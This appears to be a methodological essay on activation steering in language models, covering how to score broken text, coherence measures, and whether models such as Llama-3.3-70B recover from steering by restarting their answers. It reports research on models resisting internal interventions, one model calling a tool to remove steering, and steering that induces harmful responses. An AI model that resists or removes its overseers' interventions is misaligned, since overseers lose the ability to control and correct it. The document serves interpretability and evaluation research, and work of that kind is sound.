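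Suppose two models give the following results. Model A has the same share of broken text as the base Qwen 2.5 32B at its highest steering strength. The other figures are invented.

| | Target | Original task | Broken | "Resistance" if every non-target response counts | "Resistance" among coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 15% | 55% | 70% | 33% |
| Model B | 60% | 35% | 5% | 40% | 37% |

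A looks far more resistant than B if every non-target response counts as resistance, including broken text. When broken text is excluded, B looks slightly more resistant, with 35 of its 95 coherent responses (37%) counting as resistance, compared with 15 of 45 (33%) for A.

Dropping the broken responses creates a new problem, though, because steering affects which responses break. Imagine that at a moderate strength, 60 of 100 responses show the target and 40 do the original task. At a higher strength, 40 of the 60 target responses turn into gibberish and nothing else changes. The share of coherent responses that do the original task rises from 40% to 67%, even though no response has returned to that task. It rises only because the dropped responses all came from prompts on which the vector had produced the target.

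The bias can also be in the opposite direction if text breaks mostly on prompts where the task most strongly opposes the vector. An experimenter usually can't tell which direction the bias is in. It may not even make sense to ask what a broken response would have said if it had stayed coherent, since the same vector both breaks the text and pushes it towards the target.

Reporting bounds is safer. The lower bound is the observed on-task share, which assumes that none of the broken responses would have done the original task. The upper bound adds the broken share, which assumes that all of them would have. The range is 15% to 70% for model A and 35% to 40% for model B. B's range lies inside A's, so we can't tell from these results which model is more resistant. A clear ranking requires a steering strength at which the two ranges don't overlap, usually a lower one that produces much less broken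 text.

Bounds also help in judging a single model's results. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and built vectors from the resulting change in its activations. They added these vectors to the original model at 16 layers and gave it 313 harmful requests. The number of responses that were both harmful and coherent was 1 at a strength of 1, 117 at 2.5, 40 at 3 and 0 at 5.

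Cao and colleagues warn against interpreting the decline after a strength of 2.5 as a recovery of safe behaviour. The number of coherent responses fell from 313 at a strength of 1 to 63 at a strength of 3 and to only 4 at a strength of 5. One response at a strength of 3 began with the same formatting marker four times in a row. At that strength, 40 of the 63 coherent responses were harmful (63%), but the harmful share of all 313 could be anywhere from 13% to 93%, depending on how many of the 250 broken responses are counted as harmful. At a strength of 5 the range is 0% to 99%, so it is almost impossible to tell from this result whether the model resisted.

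In a control from the same study, Cao and colleagues built vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code and added them at a strength of 3 at four layers. None of the 313 responses was harmful, and all were coherent, so broken text can't explain the absence of harmful responses. The result doesn't show resistance either, because the vectors may never have represented harmful behaviour.

### Comparing measures of coherence

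Three-way scoring needs a reliable way to recognise broken text. The four common measures fail in different ways.

| Measure | What it catches well | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a judge model | Most kinds of broken text | Can mark fluent text as broken because it is false or off-topic |
| Perplexity under the unsteered model | Strings of unrelated words | Can favour repetitive text and penalise fluent but unusual text |
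| Repetition | Loops | Misses gibberish that doesn't repeat |
| Divergence on unrelated prompts | General damage to the model | Can miss text that breaks only in long answers or on the study's own prompts |

**Judge scores** depend heavily on the instructions given to the judge. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reproduces a widely used prompt that asks for a coherence score from 0 to 100 and reserves the top score for answers without hallucinations. In the example about France, a judge with this prompt could mark down a fluent "London" for being false, so some successful steering would count as broken text. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) avoids this by instructing the judge to ignore factual correctness.

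Relevance causes a similar problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses separate judges for the target trait and coherence, which is good practice. But the coherence judge gives its lowest scores to off-topic text as well as nonsense. That suits the study, which steers towards honesty and compassion. If a vector is meant to change the subject, the same judge would treat its most successful outputs as broken.

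**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a model. For N words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

where p is usually the probability that the unsteered model gives to each word. If the typical probability is 0.2, the perplexity is 5. If the text is stuck in a loop and the model predicts each word with a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is only 1.1, so broken text can score better than good text. Successful steering can also raise perplexity, because it produces text that the unsteered model would be unlikely to write.

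**Repetition** is easy to count. For sequences of two, three and four words, *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) divides the number of different sequences by the total number, then multiplies the three ratios. The word "food" written five times scores 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.04, while a string of unrelated words with no repeats scores 1, the maximum. Many studies, including *A Coin Flip Per Token*, also discourage repetition during generation, which makes a low repetition count weaker evidence that the text is intact. Repetition rises in long conversations even without steering, so Herbster and colleagues report the unsteered rate alongside the steered one.

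**Divergence on unrelated prompts** shows how much the vector disturbs the model where it should have no effect. One way to measure it is to compare the next-word probabilities with steering (Q) and without it (P) on the same text:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

The sum runs over all possible next words and is zero if steering changes nothing. Benchmark scores are a cruder alternative because a model's probabilities can change a lot before its answers do.

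*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on the same steered models. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, and had a judge model score the text. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer is too short to become incoherent.

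Perplexity had no clear relationship with judged coherence in the Qwen model, though it roughly followed the loss of coherence in the Llama model when the vector strengthened the persona. Scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, declined modestly but didn't reflect the early loss of coherence. The judge's definition of coherence included the absence of hallucinations, which makes the coherence scores for the hallucination persona hard to interpret, but that definition can't explain why the other five personas showed the same pattern.

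Coherence also collapsed sooner and more steeply when the vector strengthened a persona than when it suppressed one. An experimenter who measured only the persona could wrongly conclude that the model resists steering toward evil but not away from it.

Benchmarks can also reveal damage that a coherence judge misses. Herbster and colleagues chose strengths that kept average coherence at at least 90% of its normal level, but adding a fixed vector at those strengths still lowered scores on all three of their general benchmarks, including MMLU. Their results may differ from those of Izawa and colleagues because Herbster and colleagues mainly steered the prompt as well as the response.

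Even sensible limits on coherence can let through a fair amount of broken text. If a normal response scores 95 and a broken one scores 0, the 90% rule allows one response in ten to be broken. *Beyond Linear Steering* rejects a strength if more than 1 of 20 responses falls below its coherence threshold, but a strength that breaks 10% of responses would still pass about 39% of the time. These limits may be good enough for choosing a working strength, but they are too loose for comparing two models that differ by only a few percentage points.

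Most resistance studies should probably use a judge that scores only readability, check it with a repetition count, and score the target behaviour and the original task separately. The experimenter should choose the cut-off for broken text before seeing the results, then compare the judge's decisions with human labels on a sample that includes the highest steering strengths. Repeating the analysis with a stricter and a looser cut-off is also worthwhile. If the cut-off changes which model appears more resistant, the apparent difference in resistance may come from how each model's text breaks.

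## Measuring recovery in steered text

A score for a whole response can't show whether the model recovered partway through, even if broken text is counted separately. The main evidence that models recover comes from a study by McKenzie and colleagues, released in February 2026 and presented at ICML later that year. They steered five chat models towards topics unrelated to the question and counted how often a model openly restarted its answer and did better on the new attempt.

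### How the experiment counts restarts

The questions were 38 requests for ordinary explanations, such as how to add two fractions, darn a sock or fold a fitted sheet. Without steering, the models answered them well, with average scores between 87.8 and 91.8 out of 100.

McKenzie and colleagues steered each response with an SAE latent picked at random from those that passed two filters. The first excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's unsteered answer to the same question, to keep the steering topic irrelevant. The second, used only when the SAE came with labels, excluded latents with abstract labels, because a response about Hawaiian tourism is easier to recognise as off-topic than one shaped by a latent for polite refusal. They added the latent's direction at every generated token.

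They steered with each latent at its threshold, the strength at which the model's first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average across questions and random seeds. They searched for the threshold with a version of bisection designed for noisy measurements, which repeatedly narrows the range of candidate strengths.

A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, then received the question, the response and the latent's label. It was instructed to begin a new attempt only where the response explicitly started over, with words such as "Let me try again", and to treat elaboration or repetition as part of the same attempt. It scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for answering the question and avoiding the steering topic.

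Three numbers follow from these scores. The multi-attempt rate is the share of all responses with more than one attempt. The improvement rate is the share of those multi-attempt responses in which the last attempt scores higher than the first. Their product is the explicit ESR rate, which for Llama-3.3-70B is

7.4% × 51% ≈ 3.8%

In 4,877 steered responses, that makes about 360 with a restart and 185 with a successful one.

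An improvement rate of about half is not impressive by itself, because a restart that only gave the model a second try of the same average quality would still improve the score up to half of the time. A study should report the whole distribution of score changes, as McKenzie and colleagues do, to show how many restarts made the score worse and how large the changes were.

### An example of a restart

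In the best-known example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a latent that represented lists of human body positions. It began by explaining that the method depends on the position of the body. The longer transcript on McKenzie and colleagues' project page includes instructions to stand with feet together, lean forward and count each "ting" or "zap", followed by a sitting method. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised, described probability as a branch of mathematics and started to explain how to count outcomes.

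The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt lost points partly for a stray mention of Snell's law, a rule about how light bends. McKenzie and colleagues treat the mention as a remaining effect of the steering. That is plausible, but Snell's law has no obvious connection with body positions, so by then the vector may have been disrupting the text in general instead of pushing it toward that topic.

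### Rates in five models

Llama-3.3-70B restarted far more often than the other four models. The table also shows how many layers came after the steered layer, which matters for the comparison.

| Model | Steered layer | Layers remaining | Responses | Multi-attempt rate | Explicit ESR rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 of 80 | 47 | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 13 | 4,512 | At most 1.2% | 0.4% |
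| Gemma-2-27B | 22 of 46 | 24 | 4,914 | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 16 | 4,668 | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 of 26 | 10 | 4,948 | 0.1% | At most 0.1% |

Gemma-2-2B produced only five multi-attempt responses, so its improvement rate means almost nothing.

McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts (multi-attempt responses) in 7,892 trials with steering switched off. Even if only a fifth of those trials came from Llama-3.3-70B, the upper end of a 95% interval for its unsteered restart rate would be about 0.2%. However, the unsteered answers were good from the start, so the models had nothing to correct. Testing whether a model would restart without steering if its context already contained off-topic text requires a separate experiment.

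The ranking of the models doesn't depend on the choice of judge. Four other models (GPT-5-Mini, Qwen3-32B, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Flash) regraded 1,000 responses, including every one in which the original judge had found several attempts, and Llama-3.3-70B came out well ahead under all five judges. Pairs of judges agreed 90% to 96% of the time on whether a response contained several attempts. By guessing, they would have agreed only about 50% of the time, since roughly 40% to 50% of the sample had several attempts. Where both judges found several, they also agreed 90% to 96% of the time on whether the score had improved.

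The judges had the same instructions, so their agreement shows that the definition is easy to apply, but the definition could still miss some recoveries. The sample also contained only a small fraction of the responses that the original judge had marked as single attempts, so that judge could have missed more restarts than the regrading suggests.

### Could the vector have had no effect?

Calibration sets each latent's strength by its effect on the text, so a latent that barely changes the output has to be turned up until it does. First attempts by the steered Llama-3.3-70B scored 26.3 on average, against about 90 for unsteered answers. This evidence mostly rules out the usual objection to a claim of resistance, that the vector never worked.

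A successful restart is also evidence that the model resisted an effective vector. The model first wrote about body positions, which it wouldn't have done without the vector, and then returned to probability while the same vector was still present. A vector that was too weak would not have displaced the first attempt. An anti-steerable input can't easily explain the initial drift either, since the text would have moved away from the steering topic from the beginning. Even a wrong label on the latent matters little, because recovery only requires that the vector pushed the text off the task, whatever the new topic was.

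Incoherent text is harder to exclude. The judge is instructed to count even nonsense as an attempt, so a first attempt that scores 5 could be a fluent paragraph about posture or a string of unrelated words. A model that restarts after writing nonsense has recovered from a general disruption, but not necessarily from being steered toward a concept. Scoring the readability of each first attempt separately would distinguish these cases.

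McKenzie and colleagues also report that first-attempt scores are bimodal, with most responses either largely on topic or completely derailed, so the average of 30 doesn't describe a typical response. Suppose that on-topic attempts score 90 and derailed ones score 0. An average of 26.3 then means that 29% of responses stayed on topic and 71% derailed. The 29% had nothing to recover from, so the ESR rate among derailed responses would be about 5.4%, not 3.8%.

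Steering can affect two models quite differently even when they are calibrated to the same average. In one, two-thirds of responses might leave the task completely, while in the other every response might mix the task with the steering topic without making an obvious mistake. Reporting the share of first attempts that derailed, and the share of those that recovered, would make the comparison fairer.

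### What happens without individual calibration

McKenzie and colleagues also swept the steering strength in Llama-3.3-70B, this time giving every latent the same boost. They used ten levels, from three standard deviations below the average threshold to three above it. The multi-attempt rate peaked at 2.7% and the ESR rate at only 1.0%, both at boost levels slightly below the average threshold.

They attribute the lower rates to differences between latents, since the same boost overwhelms some and hardly affects others. This seems reasonable. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, about a third of latents have a threshold more than one standard deviation from the average, and no single boost suits them all. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, found similar differences among 150 concepts in three small models. Some concepts went from no visible effect to broken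 text within a narrow range of strengths, while others could be steered over a wide range.

The sweep is too small to show exactly where recovery peaks. It had about 226 responses at each level, so an ESR rate of 1.0% is roughly two responses, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 3.2%. The improvement rate reportedly peaked at 83%, at a level one standard deviation below the threshold, but that doesn't fit the other figures if it is a simple count. The smallest counts that give 83% are five improvements in six restarts, and five in 226 would be an ESR rate of 2.2%, more than twice the reported peak. The curves were probably smoothed or averaged. Their general shape is still believable, because a weak vector causes no derailment and a very strong one leaves the model unable to write a good second attempt.

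### The choice of layer

The SAE for Llama-3.3-70B learned its latents at layer 50, but McKenzie and colleagues added the latents' directions at layer 33. Because all layers share the residual stream, a direction can keep some of its meaning across layers. The text about body positions suggests that the direction behind it did, but the other directions may not have. Hodgeson (2026) reports in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an essay for the research company AE Studio, that steering at layer 50 produced far less coherent responses.

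McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 33 partly because the recoveries were easier to interpret there, and they acknowledge that this could bias the results. They suggest that steering at an earlier layer leaves the model more computation to correct the perturbation. If so, the largest model's higher ESR rate could come from its steering layer rather than its size or training, since it had 47 layers left after the vector was added and the other models had between 10 and 24.

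McKenzie and colleagues tried steering Gemma-2-27B at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because restarts were more common there, but the model's ESR rate was still below 1%. They describe no such comparison of layers for the three smaller models.

Choosing a favourable layer can also inflate the ESR rate by luck, but the 3.8% figure seems repeatable under these conditions. Steering Llama-3.3-70B at the same layer on 20 new questions, about subjects such as biology and history, gave a rate of 5.0%, or about 12 of 239 responses. The rate at a typical layer may still be lower, because this setting was chosen to make recovery visible.

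The best answer to concerns about the mismatch between layers 50 and 33 is an experiment that doesn't use an SAE. McKenzie and colleagues ran 200 random Wikipedia article titles through Llama-3.3-70B, recorded the residual stream at the steering layer for each one, and subtracted the mean. This produced a vector for each article's topic, taken from the same layer where it was later applied. In 278 responses steered with 62 of these vectors, the explicit ESR rate was 3.6% (95% interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

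This is good evidence that restarts don't depend on SAE directions or on moving a direction between layers. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of vector produce restarts equally often, because the interval runs from about half the SAE rate to well above it. The interval may also be too narrow, since the sample includes four or five responses per vector, and responses from the same vector are probably similar.

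Wikipedia vectors could also help compare the models. An experimenter can build them at any layer of any open model, and so could steer all five models at the same relative depth, then at several others. If the gap between Llama-3.3-70B and the rest persisted, the steering layer would no longer be a good explanation for it.

### Recovery without an announcement

A model can return to the task without saying that it went off topic. For example, a response might move from a paragraph about posture to one about counting outcomes, and the judge would treat the whole response as a single attempt. The explicit ESR rate therefore depends on both how often a model recovers and how often it announces the recovery. Smaller models might recover silently, which the rate would not count, or they might not recover at all.

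McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure silent recovery with what they call a holistic judge, which rated each whole response from 0 to 10 on how far it shifted from off-topic to on-topic. They then had a person rate 40 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The person and the judge roughly agreed about responses with no recovery. But the responses that the judge scored 8 or higher averaged 8.2 from the judge and only 3.3 from the person. The person gave more than 5 to only a quarter of 28 responses that the judge scored above 7. McKenzie and colleagues did not use the holistic judge for any quantitative claim.

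The judge's false positives were of three kinds. Some responses had never left the task, and the judge counted good text as recovered text. Others were entirely in a language other than English, which the judge classified as a structured recovery. The steering topic mildly contaminated the rest throughout, and the judge reported an improvement that hadn't occurred. The instructions may have encouraged these mistakes, since they stated that steering was pushing the model off topic and asked the judge to look for signs of recovery.

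Automatic judges can do better on a simpler question. Fan and colleagues asked a judge model only whether a response lacked the target concept, showed it coherently or had broken down. On 600 responses, its agreement with human annotators was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging change over time seems to be the difficult part, so it makes sense to have the judge score short pieces of text and then calculate the change from those scores.

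Token-window scoring does this. The experimenter cuts every response into windows of equal length, perhaps 50 tokens, and has a judge score each window for relevance to the task, presence of the steering topic and readability. The judge should see the windows in random order, without knowing their position or whether steering was on. Invented relevance scores for four responses show what the method adds:

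| Relevance of successive windows | Average | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 10, 75, 85 | 36 | Recovered |
| 35, 40, 35, 35, 35 | 36 | Mildly contaminated throughout |
| 85, 80, 10, 0, 5 | 36 | Derailed late |
| 85, 90, 85, 90, 90 | 88 | Never derailed |

Three of these responses have the same average, but only one recovered. A sensible rule would count a response as recovered only if it has at least two consecutive windows that are readable but off-task, followed by on-task windows until the end.

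Requiring two consecutive off-task windows matters because scoring errors add up over a long response. If a judge wrongly marks 10% of on-task windows as off-task, and the errors are independent, a ten-window response that stays on task has a 65% chance of containing at least one false derailment. The chance of two in a row is about 8%. That is still twice the explicit ESR rate, so the judge has to be much more accurate. With an error rate of 2%, the chance of two in a row falls below 0.4%. Scoring unsteered responses the same way gives a direct estimate of the false-positive rate, and a person should check a sample of the apparent recoveries.

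If a question has a checkable answer, an experimenter could test for recovery without relying on a judge's impression of relevance. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, makes a model commit to an answer before and after it expresses doubt, and checks whether a wrong answer has become right. The same check could be made before and after a suspected recovery.

### Evidence from newer models

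As of December 2026, no published work appears to have replicated explicit ESR in models newer than Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Related experiments on newer models measure other things. Hodgeson mentions plans to test more models with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal test in which Gemma 3 models of several sizes were asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while being steered with the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk". The larger models became incoherent before they answered "owl". This could be a sign of resistance, but a vector from a single pair of words may also be a poor one, particularly when neither word is the correct answer. The post suggests that larger models recall facts through more redundant circuits. It doesn't report whether any response went off task and then returned to it.

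*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removed the steering. The model called it on about 35% of turns under full-strength negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% with random vectors. So a model outside the Llama and Gemma families can respond differently to different vectors, and the random vectors provide a control that a restart rate alone lacks. But calling a tool to remove a vector is a different behaviour from returning to the task while the vector is still applied.

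Newer reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, don't necessarily use that text to recover from steering. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), steering two such models towards a different decision about using a tool changed the decision more than 53% of the time on one benchmark. The models often invented reasons for the new decision instead of returning to the old one.

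Reasoning models also restart often without steering, so the zero baseline in McKenzie and colleagues' study won't apply to them. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that 11% to 16% of responses propose more than one answer. In *VERS*, unsteered solutions to maths problems contained 27 to 29 paragraphs of doubt on average. In one set of 1,000 solutions by a small Qwen3 model, only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one.

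A steering vector can itself make a model express doubt. Reversing a direction that normally reduces doubt and adding it at low strength raised the number of doubtful paragraphs per solution from 28.7 to 53.2, with no clear change in accuracy. Counting phrases such as "wait" would have shown nearly twice as many apparent restarts, even though the text had not necessarily left the task. A replication on a reasoning model should therefore compare steered and unsteered responses to the same questions, count a restart only when it follows off-task text, and score the working separately from the final answer.

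## Testing what produces the recovery

When Llama-3.3-70B broke off its advice about body positions and wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", it could have been responding to the steering vector in its activations or to the text it had written so far, which plainly didn't explain probability. If the restart depended only on the text, it was text-conditioned correction, and the model could do the same after any off-topic passage, whoever wrote it. The claim that the model responded to the perturbation in its activations is much stronger.

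Staying on task after the restart needs a separate explanation, because the vector is still pushing the model away. McKenzie and colleagues tested the two stages with different experiments.

### Restarts from off-topic text alone

To test what causes the restart, McKenzie and colleagues took steered responses that had gone off-topic and kept only the first 500 to 2,000 characters of each. They gave these openings to Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its own answer, a technique called prefilling. The model then continued without steering, so any restart had to come from the text. For comparison, they ran the model on the same prompts with steering on throughout and no supplied opening.

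| Condition | Responses | Restarted | Restarts that improved the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500-character opening | 200 | 7.0% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,100-character opening | 192 | 13.5% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,500-character opening | 177 | 11.3% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, 2,000-character opening | 109 | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Steered, no supplied opening | Not given | 2–3% | About 50% |

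Off-topic text is enough to produce restarts. Multiplying the last two columns gives a successful restart in about 7% to 13% of the unsteered responses, but only 1% to 1.5% of the steered ones. Steering therefore produces no extra restarts that would need to be explained by the model sensing the vector. If anything, the vector seems to hinder recovery by making restarts rarer and causing half of the second attempts to fail.

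This doesn't prove that every steered restart comes from the text. The vector could suppress most text-conditioned restarts while triggering a few of its own, and the total would still be low.

The comparison is also imperfect because every unsteered run began with text that had already derailed, whereas the steered runs could include responses that never left the task. If 29% of the steered responses stayed on topic, as a simple reading of the main experiment's scores suggests, the steered restart rate among derailed responses would be about 3% to 4%, still below 7.0%.

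A bigger concern is that these prompts may not be typical, because they produced restarts in only 2% to 3% of steered responses, compared with 7.4% in the main experiment. The rate with the shortest opening is no higher than 7.4%. Restarts would still succeed less often under steering, since only 51% of those in the main experiment improved the score. It is safer to conclude that text can produce restarts about as often as steering does, and that restarts work much better without the vector.

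The four lengths had fairly few restarts, about 14, 26, 20 and 13. The rise between 500 and 1,100 characters is about two standard errors, and there is no clear trend after that.

The unsteered model may also have restarted because the opening looked foreign, since it would almost never write such text without steering. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice text that someone has inserted into their answers. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and started the answer with an argument for the option the model didn't usually choose. In 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the text as inserted but went along with it. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as inserted.

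Across their models, how well a model detected inserted text had almost no correlation with how often it departed from that text (0.08). An unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether the model returned to its own preference. This suggests that the restarts in the prefilling control depended more on the openings' topic than on how unfamiliar they looked. But choosing between two kinds of game is very different from recovering an explanation of probability, so it would be worth adding openings that a person wrote in the model's normal style but about the wrong topic.

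The high success rate without steering has a plausible explanation too. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The 14 models corrected the error much less often when it appeared in their own answer, with an average shortfall of 64.5%. At that average, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in the user's message would correct about 28% of those in its own answer. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this shortfall by 89.3%, without any training.

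Most of the errors in Tsui's study were in arithmetic and mathematical reasoning, so the percentages won't carry over to off-topic text. Still, the result helps explain the two figures in the prefilling control. Models seldom correct text in their own answers, but a restart phrase such as "Wait" is strong context, and a correction often follows it.

### How to test for sensing with the text held fixed

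The experiments so far leave one combination of text and vector without a restart rate:

| Text so far | Vector off | Vector on |
|---|---|---|
| On the task | 0% | Not reported |
| Off the task | 7.0–13.5% | 2–3% of all steered responses |

The missing combination, on-topic text with the vector on, would be the most informative. An experimenter could take a good unsteered answer, run the model over it with the vector on, and measure the probability of a restart phrase at each position. Repeating the run without the vector would give the baseline. If the vector raises the probability of a restart while the text is still on topic, off-topic text can't be the cause of the increase.

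The same comparison on off-topic text would show whether the vector has any effect beyond that of reading the text. Both tests need many different vectors, because any single vector might happen to promote the word "Wait" directly.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) held the text fixed in this way. It fine-tuned several 7B models to write out the successive states of a system with known rules, then altered a model's internal representation of one state without changing the written text. The model applied the next rule to the altered state, so an internal change can affect what a model does next even when the visible text doesn't show the change.

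A higher restart probability on good text could have another explanation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Lederman and Mahowald on the possibility that a steered model reports an anomaly because steering makes ordinary text seem unusual to it. A model steered towards body positions might treat a correct paragraph about probability as unusual and "correct" itself by switching to body positions, so the experimenter should also check which topic follows the restart.

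Asking models directly about steering has produced little evidence that they can tell it apart from odd text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a concept vector in some trials, told the model in a message that it was obsessed with the concept in others, without steering it, and used ordinary trials as controls. When the only choices were "injected thought" or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B rarely reported an injection in control trials and often reported one in steered trials, but it also reported one after the obsession message. When they added an option for manipulation through the prompt, the model performed near chance.

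Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They don't claim that models can't monitor their activations, and a model that can't name the source of a disturbance might still respond to it. Their obsession message would also be useful in a recovery study because it could push a response off-topic without a vector. The experimenter could then compare restart rates for the message and the vector at the same level of derailment.

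### Staying on the task while the vector pushes

McKenzie and colleagues regard what happens after the restart as the stronger evidence of resistance. On-topic text might be enough to keep a model on-topic, so they tested how far it helps. They used 447 episodes of explicit ESR from Llama-3.3-70B and scored the continuation under three conditions, all with steering on:

| Condition | Mean score |
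|---|---|
| No prefix | 8.7 |
| On-topic prefix of matched length | 30.4 |
| Natural text after the restart | 54.5 |

Natural recovery improved the score by 45.8 points over the condition with no prefix. The on-topic prefix improved it by 21.7 points, or 47% of that gain. The remaining 24.1-point difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Some such effect of on-topic text is to be expected. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, the researchers combine steering and context in one formula for the log-odds that a model shows a behaviour:

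log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, b is the model's starting tendency, and N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Steering contributes a fixed amount, while each example adds evidence, though less than the one before it. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results when Llama-3.1-8B answered Yes/No questions about personas.

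Suppose the behaviour is staying on the task, steering and the starting tendency together contribute −3 to the log-odds, and γ and α are both 0.5. With 16 pieces of on-topic context, the log-odds are −1 and the model stays on the task 27% of the time. With 64 pieces, the log-odds are +1 and it stays on the task 73% of the time. The added text has outweighed the vector, although the vector is as strong as before and nothing in the model has reacted to it.

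Treating a model's own sentences as examples is a loose analogy. It also implies that off-topic sentences would count as evidence for staying off-topic, so the formula can explain why a recovery lasts but not why the model restarts. The restart needs another explanation, such as a tendency, learned in training, to correct obvious mistakes.

The remaining 53% could also be an effect of the text rather than of resistance. Naturally recovered text follows a restart phrase, and Tsui's results suggest that such a phrase can have a large effect of its own. The recovered text may also differ from the matched prefix in how directly it addresses the question.

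### Did selecting successful restarts inflate the score?

Explicit ESR counts only restarts that improved the score, so the average of 54.5 covers only successful second attempts, whereas the continuations from the matched prefix were not selected for success.

This kind of selection can make restarting appear to help a lot even when it has no effect. If both attempts got random scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, each would average 50 overall. But among the responses where the second attempt beat the first, the first would average 33 and the second 67.

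The main experiment allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. About 51% of restarts improved the score there. If the other 49% scored 8.7 on average, the same as with no prefix, the average over all restarts would be

0.51 × 54.5 + 0.49 × 8.7 ≈ 32.1

That is only 1.7 points above the matched prefix, and the unexplained share would fall from 53% to about 7%. If failed restarts averaged 20 instead, the overall average would be 37.6 and the unexplained share 25%. These scores for failed restarts are guesses, but the selection could plausibly account for most of the gap, and a small p-value does not rule this out.

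The main experiment produced only about 185 successful restarts, so most of the 447 episodes in this sample must come from other runs, which McKenzie and colleagues don't identify. The sample's score without a prefix, 8.7, is also well below the main experiment's average first-attempt score of 26.3. These episodes may involve unusually effective vectors, or the selection may have favoured responses with poor first attempts. If the baseline were 26.3, the on-topic prefix would account for only about 15% of the gain, so the 47% estimate depends heavily on the baseline. The 24.1-point gap between the prefix and natural recovery depends on how the episodes were selected, though not on the baseline.

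A better comparison would include every restart, successful or not, from a new set of steered responses. The experimenter would cut each response immediately after the restart phrase, generate perhaps 20 new continuations from that point with steering on, and score all of them. Since the cut comes before the second attempt begins, the quality of that attempt can't affect which restarts are included.

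For each episode, the experiment would also use the same question and vector to generate continuations from a plain on-topic prefix and from that prefix preceded by a restart phrase. The difference in scores would measure the phrase's effect. The scores should cover only newly generated text, with the same number of tokens in each continuation, so that a good prefix doesn't raise the score by itself.

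One more condition would test whether the model's earlier steered activations matter. When a transformer generates a new token, its attention layers use stored information about the previous tokens, and in a steered response that information reflects the vector's influence. The experimenter could recompute the stored information from the same text with the vector off, then switch the vector back on for the new tokens. If the scores stayed the same, the recovery would depend on the text and the current steering, not on stored effects of earlier steering. If the scores fell, the earlier activations would have contributed something that the text alone doesn't provide.

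### Removing 26 latents

The most direct evidence about the internal cause of restarts comes from an ablation, which removes part of a network's activity to see what changes. McKenzie and colleagues generated an unsteered answer to each of their 38 questions, then shuffled the answers, pairing each with the wrong question. They searched for SAE latents that responded differently to matched and mismatched pairs and found 26. During steered generation, they set all 26 to zero.

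After the ablation, the explicit ESR rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from about 185 successes to 137, with nearly 4,900 responses in each condition. The share of responses with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. The average first-attempt score hardly changed, from 26.3 to 27.4, so the model had about as much to correct as before.

To check whether removing any 26 latents would have the same effect, they repeated the experiment with three random sets that matched the original latents in how often and how strongly they were active. This is a good control. Across 14,450 responses, the ESR rate with the random sets removed was 4.2%, slightly above the 3.8% with no latents removed. Removing the original latents lowered the rate to 2.8%, a fall of about 2.8 standard errors if the responses are independent.

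The result shows that these latents contribute to restarts, but not that they detect steering. McKenzie and colleagues found them by comparing unsteered texts, so the latents respond to something that is present without a steering vector. That fits correction based on the text at least as well as it fits detection of the steering itself.

It isn't clear that all 26 latents detect off-topic text. Eighteen were more active on mismatched answers, though four of those differences could easily be due to chance. The other eight were more active on matched answers. Their automatic labels include "Expressions of dismay or realizing mistakes" and formal acknowledgments sections in academic writing. Some may help the model write a restart phrase rather than detect the need for one. Removing those would reduce explicit ESR even if the model detected its mistakes as often as before.

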